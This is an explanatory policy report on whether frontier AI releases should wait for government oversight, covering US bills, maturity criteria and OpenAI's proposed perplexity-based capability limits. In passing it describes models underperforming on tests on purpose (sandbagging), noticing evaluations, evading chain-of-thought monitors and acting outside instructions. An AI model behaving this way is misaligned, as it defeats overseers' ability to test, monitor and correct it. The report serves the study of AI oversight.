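The comparison with AI has limits. Drug approval takes years, whereas the longest fixed delays of 2026 lasted a few months. A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, while a dangerous model can harm people who have never used it, so customers' own caution gives less protection. Two parts of the comparison do carry over. Much of the loss Peltzman found came from drugs that companies never brought to market, and a costly approval process could likewise discourage new AI developers. Officials are also blamed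 more for harm from a product they approved than for delaying a product's benefits, because the harm is much easier to see.

#### What a delay costs the developer

Developers lose money too. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that companies recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a six-week delay removes about a third of it. But this assumes that competitors don't have to wait. A rule that delayed all companies equally would mostly postpone the profitable period, though each company would still have to finance its data centres for longer. Equal delays also wouldn't answer Ball's other objection, that companies invest in data centres on the assumption of a worldwide market, which would shrink if a rule limited customers to a small approved group.

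### Whether rivals would fill the gap

If one developer holds back a dangerous model, the public is safer only until someone else releases an equivalent one. If a rival is *L* months behind, delaying release protects the public for at most *L* months, however long the delay.

Estimates suggest that *L* is fairly short. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models about four months behind the frontier. AISI's July estimate for cyber tasks was four to seven months. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than six to 12 months behind. American rivals are even closer. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, around the time Anthropic was holding back its own.

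By these figures, a six-week delay is short enough to give six full weeks of protection. A company that delayed release by a year on its own might get only four months of protection before a comparable open-weight model came out. The figures are averages across many tasks, and a rival could be closer on the one capability that made the model dangerous.

A rival's lag can differ from the time it would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The AI Futures Project, as Gan reports, puts the leading country four to eight months ahead but thinks its closest rival would need about a year to draw level if the leader halted. The follower may be slower, and it may also depend on the leader. In *distillation*, a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* reports that Amodei wants the United States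 to crack down on alleged distillation by Chinese companies. They can't distil an unreleased model through a public service, so holding one back could slow them down as well.

Opinions differ on how much the United States could slow down on its own. thezvi thinks the country's lead is larger than Amodei says, especially if Chinese developers had to advance the frontier themselves. mtslive, in *America First*, asks whether the United States could act unilaterally, since no other country can produce a frontier model. In May, however, Anthropic wrote that Chinese laboratories had much less computing power but were "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models.

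Safety testing alone would have little effect on the race with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the direct cost at about a thousandth of the cost of training a frontier model. People working at AI companies suggested a total of about 1%, including staff, complexity and delay. These estimates are for required tests, but waiting several months for a new law would cost much more.

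#### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. It removed that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety rules. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while it is level with a careless one, the careless one takes the lead. But the new policy gives the least protection in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, and Anthropic itself judges how close the race is. Nine months later, the company delayed a model despite describing leads of only a few months. It can still choose to wait, but the old policy had committed it to do so.

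#### China's response

Amodei wrote in his September essay that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, and that the United States should keep its restrictions on selling China advanced chips. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

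This doesn't settle whether China would accept a limit that bound both countries. Guo also said that all parties should work together, and Beijing had reason to reject a proposal that combined a slowdown with measures to keep China behind. The October article in Common Dreams notes that Washington had not offered Beijing a verifiable agreement on frontier AI. After his September summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump agreed only to a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

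China already requires certain generative AI services to undergo security assessments, as an opinion article in Observer points out. These assessments focus heavily on controlling content and maintaining social stability, so they may do little about the risks that worry Amodei.

### Whether it helps if the company keeps using the model

A finished model can do harm in three ways. Outsiders can misuse it, it can act on its own inside the company, and it can help build a more dangerous successor. Delaying its release prevents outsiders from misusing it, unless someone steals the model, but doesn't directly address the other two harms.

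Gan uses *state hazard* for the danger from having a model of a given capability in use, which builds up each month, and *step hazard* for the danger from advancing to a stronger model. A pause in development stops the step hazard but leaves the state hazard of models already in use. Delaying release removes the part of the state hazard that comes from public use, but the step hazard remains because the company can go on to the next model.

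A delay could even speed up that work. In Gan's scenario, a company devotes half its computing to capability research, 5% to safety research and the remaining 45% to customers. Suppose it had set aside a third of the customers' share for the new model. If it holds the model back and moves that computing to capability research, that research gets 65% of the total instead of 50% and runs about 14% faster. If it moves the computing to safety research, safety's share rises from 5% to 20%. The effect of a delay therefore depends partly on how the company uses the freed computing, and a rule that covered only release would leave that choice to the company.

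The intrusions that began in testing or training strengthen this objection. Long delays would also prolong the time in which outsiders know little about the most capable models.

But public release adds the danger of misuse by the public. A few thousand employees are much easier to vet and monitor than a billion users, and few of them are likely to want help with a weapon or a fraud. Delaying release is therefore a good response to misuse, but a poor one to a model that acts outside its instructions.

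### Who wants to wait, and for what

The October article in Common Dreams comes close to proposing that releases wait for a licensing law, but it would have Congress postpone frontier developers' share offerings, not their releases, until it had created a federal licence. The licence would require an independent evaluation before deployment and give an authority the power to pause training. Anthropic sold its shares in November without such a licence. Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence would go further by also pausing advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place.

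Others would slow release but leave research alone. The Observer article takes this view and compares AI companies to drug laboratories, which can experiment freely but have to test a product before selling it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an AI model might escape the laboratory or help design its successor, and an experimental drug doesn't do either.

Amodei wants to slow both, though he says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman and Elon Musk endorsed his September essay. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the waiting periods Amodei proposed in November are too short to stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, another nonprofit, agrees with much of the November essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted would have restricted the government's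 power to block dangerous models, except when the models posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Their argument applies to internal use as well as release, because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, no matter who builds it. According to Bostrom, they still seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay.

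President Trump is the most powerful opponent of slowing down. In September he called such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, and said "whoever wins AI wins". He has accepted one wait, the 30 days in his own executive order.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan would give too much power to a regulator that nobody has made trustworthy. He also thinks that rules only companies with many lawyers can meet would protect the companies that helped write them. The Blaze opinion article *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) adds that these warnings have been wrong before. Amodei was OpenAI's research director in 2019 when it withheld GPT-2, a model that now looks primitive. That is a fair reason to demand evidence, but the intrusions of 2026 actually happened, whereas OpenAI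 was worried in 2019 about fake news and spam that people might produce with its model.

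## Who could hold back a release, and when oversight would be mature

People who want developers to wait for oversight rarely explain how anyone would know it was in place. In early December, the advocacy group Irreplaceable began campaigning to halt all frontier AI development. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, thinks a halt would give Congress enough time to write good legislation, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

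A good law would not be enough, though. Congress could pass one in June, and the agency responsible might have no testers until the following spring. If the delay ended when the president signed the law, developers could release models that nobody was yet able to judge. But waiting until oversight is "adequate" would let opponents of AI extend the delay indefinitely, because they could always say that it was not adequate yet.

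### What "mature" has to mean

Both sides need a test they can apply. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes one for the government's reviews of new models. A developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to find out which models the government reviews, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can challenge a decision and what the public will learn. This is a good test of fairness, but a review could pass it and still miss a dangerous model, so the criteria below add the powers and skills a reviewer needs.

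| Criterion | How to check that it exists |
|---|---|
| Power to stop a model | A statute names an official who can block or suspend a model, and sets a penalty large enough to matter |
| Published thresholds | A developer can predict, before training ends, whether its model will need a review |
| Valid tests | Testers find most of the dangers that someone has deliberately planted in trial models |
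| Skilled staff | The testing body finishes on time even when several models arrive together |
| Independence | Developers do not choose, pay or dismiss the people who test their models |
| Deadlines | The law sets a maximum length for a review and states what happens when time runs out |
| Appeal | A developer gets written reasons and can argue its case before a judge |
| Reach | The rules cover use inside the company, and foreign models that companies offer in the country |

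Published thresholds, deadlines and appeals mainly protect developers and their customers. A government without them could still block a dangerous model, but it could also block a harmless one for political reasons. The other criteria protect the public, and a delay meant for safety should not end until those criteria are met.

The best way to check a test is to try it on models deliberately made dangerous, because nobody knows the right answer for a new model. An independent group could train several models to hide a dangerous skill, mix them with harmless ones and ask the testers to tell them apart. In the earlier example of waiting for information, delay was worthwhile only if tests caught more than 80% of dangerous models. A legislature could choose a different threshold, but it should set one in advance.

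The number of staff needed depends on how many reviews overlap. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released six models a year that needed a 30-day review, there would be 30 reviews a year, with an average of about 2.5 under way at once. If releases came at random, a body with three teams would have more than three reviews to do about a quarter of the time. But releases tend to cluster, as when Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, so the body would need spare teams.

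Deadlines are hard to design because the rules must settle what happens if testing is unfinished when time runs out. De Mooy would let the model be released unless the government invokes a defined legal power and states its reasons. Khan identifies the weakness of such a rule in a framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, which would let developers release a model if the government's testers had not finished. The rule's strength would therefore depend on the agency's capacity to finish on time. If models had to wait for the testers instead, a staff shortage would block their release. A reasonable compromise is to allow release unless the testers have already found a serious danger, with one short extension if they can name the evidence they still need.

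Oversight can never cover every model. A government can stop companies in its own country from hosting a foreign model, but it can't recall weights that a foreign developer has published. If oversight had to control those weights to count as mature, the delay would never end.

### What exists in the United States

The closest thing to a federal review is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The White House later said it would keep the framework secret. De Mooy accepts that officials have to classify some details of their tests but points out that they can still publish the thresholds. For decades, the US government has published the encryption strength or computing performance at which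 companies have export-control obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

The order does not meet the legal power criterion, because an executive order can't create new duties or penalties unless a statute already allows them. Companies have cooperated anyway, probably because resisting would leave them worse off. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay by a former Trump White House staffer, describes the result as a licensing system in practice. According to the essay, the government appears to have asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies. Nobody, including the officials, seemed to know what a developer had to do to get permission for a wider release.

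The government can also use export controls, a blunter tool, as it did to take Claude Fable 5 offline. TechCentral reports that Anthropic got the model back after a negotiation that the company said had no rules, protocol or playbook. The government has not published its grounds for taking another model offline, and De Mooy found no defined process for reinstating one. It also has not published its criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations that have early access to restricted models.

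#### CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the natural place for government testers. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that by May CAISI had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway doubts that CAISI is independent because it calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government.

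CAISI also had a troubled first half of 2026. Officials hired a director who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired him within a few days, according to Hyperdimensional. Much of the remaining staff was reportedly under a stop-work order and couldn't even communicate with other agencies. De Mooy adds that the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI may have recovered since then, but it would have to rebuild when hiring is difficult. Hatheway notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, which also has most of the computing power.

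#### The September accord

In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. The Associated Press reports that it is voluntary and consists largely of measures such as internal and external safety audits. These measures may give outsiders more information. But an auditor could not stop a release, and a company that ignored its auditor's warning would violate the accord without breaking the law.

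#### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators come closer to meeting the criterion for skilled staff than any group inside the government. Amodei committed Anthropic to using them in September, and says the accord advocated similar steps for the rest of the industry. The main evidence of what they can do is METR's work at Anthropic. METR estimated how much faster the company was improving its models, which is the kind of measurement a regulator would need to enforce a speed limit.

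The study also shows why 30 days may be too short. METR needed about eleven weeks, even though it already knew Anthropic's models. A government team would have to finish in less than half that time, unless it began work long before the planned release. Continuous access would solve this, because evaluators already working inside the company can start while the model is still in training.

Access and independence remain weak. Members of Congress can't check METR's estimate because of Anthropic's redactions. Evaluators still have less access than employees do. Hatheway points out that METR gets computing credits from some of the companies it evaluates. METR has good reason to protect its reputation for honesty, but the companies could withdraw its access. A statute could fix that by guaranteeing evaluators access and paying them from public funds.

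Judged by the eight criteria, the United States has some power to stop a model and a nominal 30-day limit. It has skilled testers, though most work outside the government. It has no published thresholds, no demonstrated standard for its tests and no appeals process designed for developers.

### Who would decide under each proposal

The main proposals differ most in who could stop a model and on what grounds.

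| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers a hold | How the hold ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Presumably when the risk has passed |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | The federal government | Officials judge a model unsafe | A federal court can overturn the decision |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | The Department of Energy, which runs the tests | The model passes a threshold of computing power | After the tests |
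| Sanders and Casar ban | Congress, in the law itself | The model counts as superintelligent | Never, for superintelligence |
| Hassabis's standards body | A board with an independent majority | Any frontier model | After up to 30 days at first, and later when the model passes |
| Amodei's June plan | The government, using outside tests | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | When the model meets the standard |
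| Amodei's November principles | The government, under a future law | The model reaches a capability threshold | When safety and security have improved to match |

#### The FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, has three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Large developers would have to publish a risk framework, hire an auditor every year and publish a report before they deploy a new model. According to BillTrack50, which summarises legislation, licensed "independent verification organizations" would also continually assess whether the very largest developers' frameworks do enough about catastrophic risk.

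A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would license these assessors and write the rules. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, gives the official 180 days to write three sets of rules, including the minimum requirements for frameworks and the system for licensing assessors.

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development as well as its deployment. This would let the government act on a model that a company uses only internally, a clear advantage over a rule that takes effect at release. Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

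But this is an emergency power, and nothing in these summaries requires the secretary to approve each model before release. Suppose an assessor finds that a model gives useful help with a pathogen, and the developer plans to release it in three months. The developer could argue that the danger, though serious, is not yet imminent. If the secretary waited until the week of release, a court would have little time to consider the order. The law would be better if it said that a planned release of such a model counts as an imminent danger.

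The sponsors also disagree about state law. Rep. Obernolte's office presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has been rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her version would also add audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and she may go ahead without him.

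The timing of preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, may matter as much as its scope. Khan warns of a gap if Congress cancels state laws before the federal system can work. If state rules lapsed on the day the president signed the FRONTIER Act, developers could operate without either state or federal rules for at least the 180 days of rulemaking. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

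#### The Senate's competing bills

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give AI developers a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. By the end of September, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

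Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have a more definite plan. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers above a computing-power threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It comes closer than any other American bill to a routine pre-release review, but its enforcement provisions don't cover internal use. The two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

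A computing threshold is easy to publish, and a developer knows before training whether its model will exceed it. But De Mooy warns that computing power is a poor measure of danger. More efficient algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power, and further training can make a finished model more capable without pushing it over the threshold. She would use computing power only to decide which models to examine, and tests of dangerous capabilities to decide what happens next.

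#### A permanent ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar would take the decision away from officials almost completely. Their ban would cover systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and systems able to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government, according to a summary of the bill quoted by WLRN.

The first definition needs much more detail before anyone can apply it. Models already exceed most people at mathematics and programming, but they still make mistakes that few people would make. A regulator would have to decide how many abilities count and whether to compare the model with an average person or an expert. The second definition describes something much more alarming, but a test for it would be dangerous to run, and a capable model could easily fail it on purpose. The bill also includes a temporary pause on advanced development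 until federal regulations are in place. The bill's sponsors would have to define what those regulations must achieve for the pause to end, and the maturity criteria would help them do that.

#### An industry-funded standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the government oversees. The new body would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for deception. At first, developers would voluntarily share models for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI gave the plan some support within a day.

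The order of this plan is unusually sensible, because companies would try out the tests before the tests became legally binding. But Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests were "effective and robust", or by when. Companies that fund the body might be slow to agree. The government could use the planted-danger test to decide without relying on those companies.

Hassabis would apply the rules to open and closed models from any country. TechCentral notes that he did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers take part. The United States could refuse them access to its market and stop American cloud companies from hosting their models. These measures would keep the models from most ordinary customers, but not from people who download the weights.

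#### Amodei's two plans

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei compared AI regulation to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Under his proposal, a qualified outsider would test every model above a computing threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government licenses and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable, but its power would be limited to those four areas, with protections against political favouritism.

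He said Anthropic favoured disclosure in 2023 and 2024 because it was not yet clear what form the dangers would take, and detailed rules might have missed the real ones. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules.

Aircraft certification is a useful comparison because the FAA checks a design before passengers fly and can ground it later. The comparison is limited because an aircraft can't recognise a test flight and perform differently, while OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra can underperform on purpose when told to. An AI regulator therefore has to check whether a model is deliberately underperforming on its tests, which the FAA doesn't have to do with aircraft.

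Amodei sets out five principles in his November essay: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The main change from June is that government would also have power over training and internal research. For example, he proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor. If the new model doubled the speed of research, this wait would set research back by 30 to 45 days, by the formula used earlier for Anthropic's 14-day wait. The wait would also allow a good deal of internal testing and, near the upper end, a study as long as METR's.

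Unlike Obernolte, Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed. He also says a company that follows the rules should remain liable for harm its carelessness causes. thezvi agrees with him on both points and would let Congress override state law on frontier models only for the specific things a federal law already covers.

### Objections to giving anyone this power

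#### Officials could abuse it

An official who can block a dangerous model can also use that power to punish a company for its politics. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, said after the Fable 5 order that export controls had become a "standing policy tool" against any company that becomes "inconvenient". The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* says a government could use a shutdown power to censor companies whose models produce content it dislikes.

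Cato proposes a clear threshold, with a judge to decide whether the government has met it. It cites a draft that Anthropic gave to lawmakers, which uses the same thresholds as the state laws, 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are clear, but they are easier to apply after a disaster than before a release, when an official has to predict what the model would do. Someone determined to block a model could predict enough harm to meet the threshold.

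A threshold based on test results would leave less room for this. For example, the law could allow a hold if people without training in biology completed a dangerous laboratory task far more often with the model than with an internet search. The government would have to show the judge the results, in secret if necessary. Because this would take time, the law could let the official suspend a model immediately in an emergency and require a judge to confirm or cancel the order within a few days.

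#### The developers could control the regulator

AI companies have most of the access, computing power and experience needed to test frontier models. Khan warns that a regulator able to update its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly complains that processes limited to companies solve the companies' problems and let governments appear to be doing something. Strict tests could also protect the largest developers by making it expensive for new ones to reach the frontier.

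Open consultation on each change to the standards would reduce the influence of any one company. If developers paid a fixed levy to the government, and the government chose the testers, a strict tester would not risk losing a client. Khan thinks government testing might be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors, because there are few frontier developers. The burden on newcomers is harder to remove, but the exemption Hassabis proposes for start-ups and academic systems would delay it until a company had built a frontier model.

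Holding models back can also concentrate power. Hyperdimensional's essay argues that if only a narrow group has the best AI, it will probably consist of organisations that already have great economic and political power. This objection is strong against a long staged release with secret criteria, but much weaker against a 30-day review after which everyone gets the model.

#### The tests might not be good enough

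Loss of control and self-improvement are among the risks that worry developers most, and Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure either. Agreeing on definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

Companies may also learn to satisfy a rule without becoming safer. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate one. He expects a company determined to game a required risk report could do so. He also notes that the major developers already test their models and use outside testers, so a law requiring tests would add little unless a bad result had consequences.

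Hyperdimensional argues that developers can't learn what good safeguards look like without large-scale public use. Anthropic, for example, could have improved Fable 5's guardrails faster by seeing how people used the model. This is probably true of false refusals, which a developer can find by watching ordinary users. But public use is a poor way to learn whether a model can help make a pathogen, because the first clear evidence could be an attack.

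Because some tests are still weak, a law should give legal force to the good ones first. SecureBio could already measure how often GPT-6 Astra's safeguards refused dangerous biology requests, and testers can measure whether a model finds and exploits software flaws. From the day it takes effect, the law could block the release of any model that fails tests like these. For loss of control, it could start by requiring access for evaluators and publication of results, then add a power to block releases once the tests could reliably find planted problems.

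### What the new Congress could pass

The November elections improved the prospects for a law, but not enough to make one likely without Trump's consent. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats according to Lau and colleagues, or at least 258 according to the Associated Press' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026).

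| Step | Votes needed | Republican votes needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a veto would be hard, or would require rules too weak to be very useful. He guesses it would take another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face breach to change that.

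Trump's position is less fixed than his speeches suggest. After the election he said, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," but added that he was open to working with Democrats if they had good ideas (Boston 25 News, *Election 2026*, 2026). *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) reports that Sanders thinks Trump can be persuaded because he "changes his mind every day". Public opinion gives Trump some reason to shift, since 64% of Americans in a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, thought AI was developing too fast.

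Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats might fit their proposals to the legislative framework the White House published in March. The framework asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity prices, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. None of those goals would let anyone hold back a dangerous model, so a bill that kept closely to them could avoid a veto but would not create an oversight regime.

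Congress could make progress without a separate AI law. Wiblin suggests putting money for CAISI into a government or military funding bill, which a president would have a strong reason to sign. The money would not give CAISI power over releases, but it could improve its staff and tests before such a power exists. Congressional committees could also make company staff testify under oath about which models their companies are training and whether they have hidden embarrassing test results. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest in several areas to create openings for legislation, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

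Lawmakers have some work to build on. Nat Purser, from a research institute that supports compulsory audits, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement published by Capitol Releases. More than two dozen House members have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills. But in early December, the Associated Press found no agreement on which ideas a final bill should include or whether it should override state law.

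Even with a quick agreement, mature oversight would take a long time. H.R. 9925 expires with the current Congress on 3 January, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. If the president signed a new version on 1 July 2027, which would be fast for a law of this kind, and the under secretary took the full 180 days to write the rules, they would be ready on 28 December. Assessors would still have to obtain licences, hire people and show that their tests worked, so the whole system would realistically be ready some time in 2028.

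A developer that held back a model until then would wait more than a year, but comparable open-weight models have recently followed about four months behind the frontier. An agreement among all American developers would not prevent such releases, because Chinese companies could still publish their weights. A delay of a few months could be enough to create part of a regime, such as a trained testing team with access to unreleased models and legal authority to block those that fail tests for cyber and biological weapons. A fund for CAISI would help build the team, but the authority to block models would still require a new law.

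## Making release depend on whether a model can be monitored

A developer that waited for mature oversight could wait until 2028. A rule of *conditional release* might shorten the wait by letting a model advance or go on sale once it meets a stated safety condition, whether or not Congress has acted. OpenAI already applies its own condition to GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed a shared condition for all frontier developers, based on how well people can monitor the models.

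### Pachocki's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the proposal on 22 November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree on how to measure their models' general ability and on a first limit. Nobody would go past that limit until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". Developers would then set further limits in the same way.

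This is a limit on development, so it is stricter than a rule about release. A company could not build a model beyond the limit, even if only its own staff would use it.

Pachocki's example of a milestone is developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are becoming less reliable as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. He expects this to get worse, and he expects models to notice more often that they are being tested.

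He sees urgency because of what happened in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and after it upgraded to a stronger model, solutions began to arrive one after another. He thinks a similar rush of discoveries about pretraining could come as soon as 2027. AI would also speed up work on monitoring, but he doubts that monitoring would keep up.

### What log-perplexity measures

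Pachocki wants to base the limit partly on *log-perplexity*, also called cross-entropy loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gave the *i*-th token a probability of *pᵢ*, its log-perplexity on that text is −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*. A lower score is better, and a score of zero would mean the model had predicted every token with certainty.

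Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to that average, or about 2.15. The model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

In the table below, the log-perplexities are Pachocki's. The perplexities and probabilities follow from them by the same arithmetic.

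| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Above about 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model that began solving open problems | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
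| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | New capabilities that he cannot name |

The range in the last row is an extrapolation of where new capabilities may appear (Exame, 2026), not the proposed limit. Pachocki set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

### Problems with the measure

Pachocki admits four weaknesses, including that scores are hard to compare because developers test on different texts and train on different data. His own figures come from a held-out part of OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

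Developers also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same probability, *e*⁻⁸⁰, to a passage of 300 bytes. If one model divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, the first scores 0.8 per token and the second 1.0, though neither predicted the passage better. Measuring bits per byte instead would give both models about 0.38. thezvi reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests using that measure. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because it uses the same tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. Its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819, which Suleyman considers similar to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol.

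A limit would also give developers a reason to score badly. A company could leave most code out of pretraining, do poorly on a test made of code, and teach the model to program later. A neutral body that tested models on its own secret texts, covering many subjects, would be harder to fool.

The most serious weakness is that the score doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's progress between the two came mostly from later training and the move to reasoning models. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all of that progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) raised the same problem with laws that rely on the scale of pretraining.

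Even so, a perplexity threshold is better than the computing power thresholds in current laws, because perplexity falls when a better algorithm produces a stronger model with the same amount of computing power.

Pachocki also concedes that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. A score of 0.75 doesn't show whether a model can help make a pathogen. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. A dangerous ability could therefore appear before a model reaches a limit chosen in advance. But this unpredictability is also why Pachocki wants a limit, since tests of specific abilities can find only the dangers that someone has thought to test for.

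The last weakness is that nobody knows how low the score can go. Some text is unpredictable, so no model will reach zero. If the lowest possible score were 0.6, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.4, the same fall would remove a quarter. Evenly spaced limits therefore wouldn't necessarily correspond to equal increases in ability.

Perplexity is therefore better suited to triggering a closer examination than to deciding the result. Pachocki proposes using it with other measurements, which would have to include tests of the finished model. The figures can be useful before anyone works out how to compare companies, because a sharp fall between two models from the same company is informative by itself. thezvi wants Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, but adds that American securities law may make this risky for Anthropic until its post-IPO quiet period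 ends on 14 December.

### Monitorability as the first test

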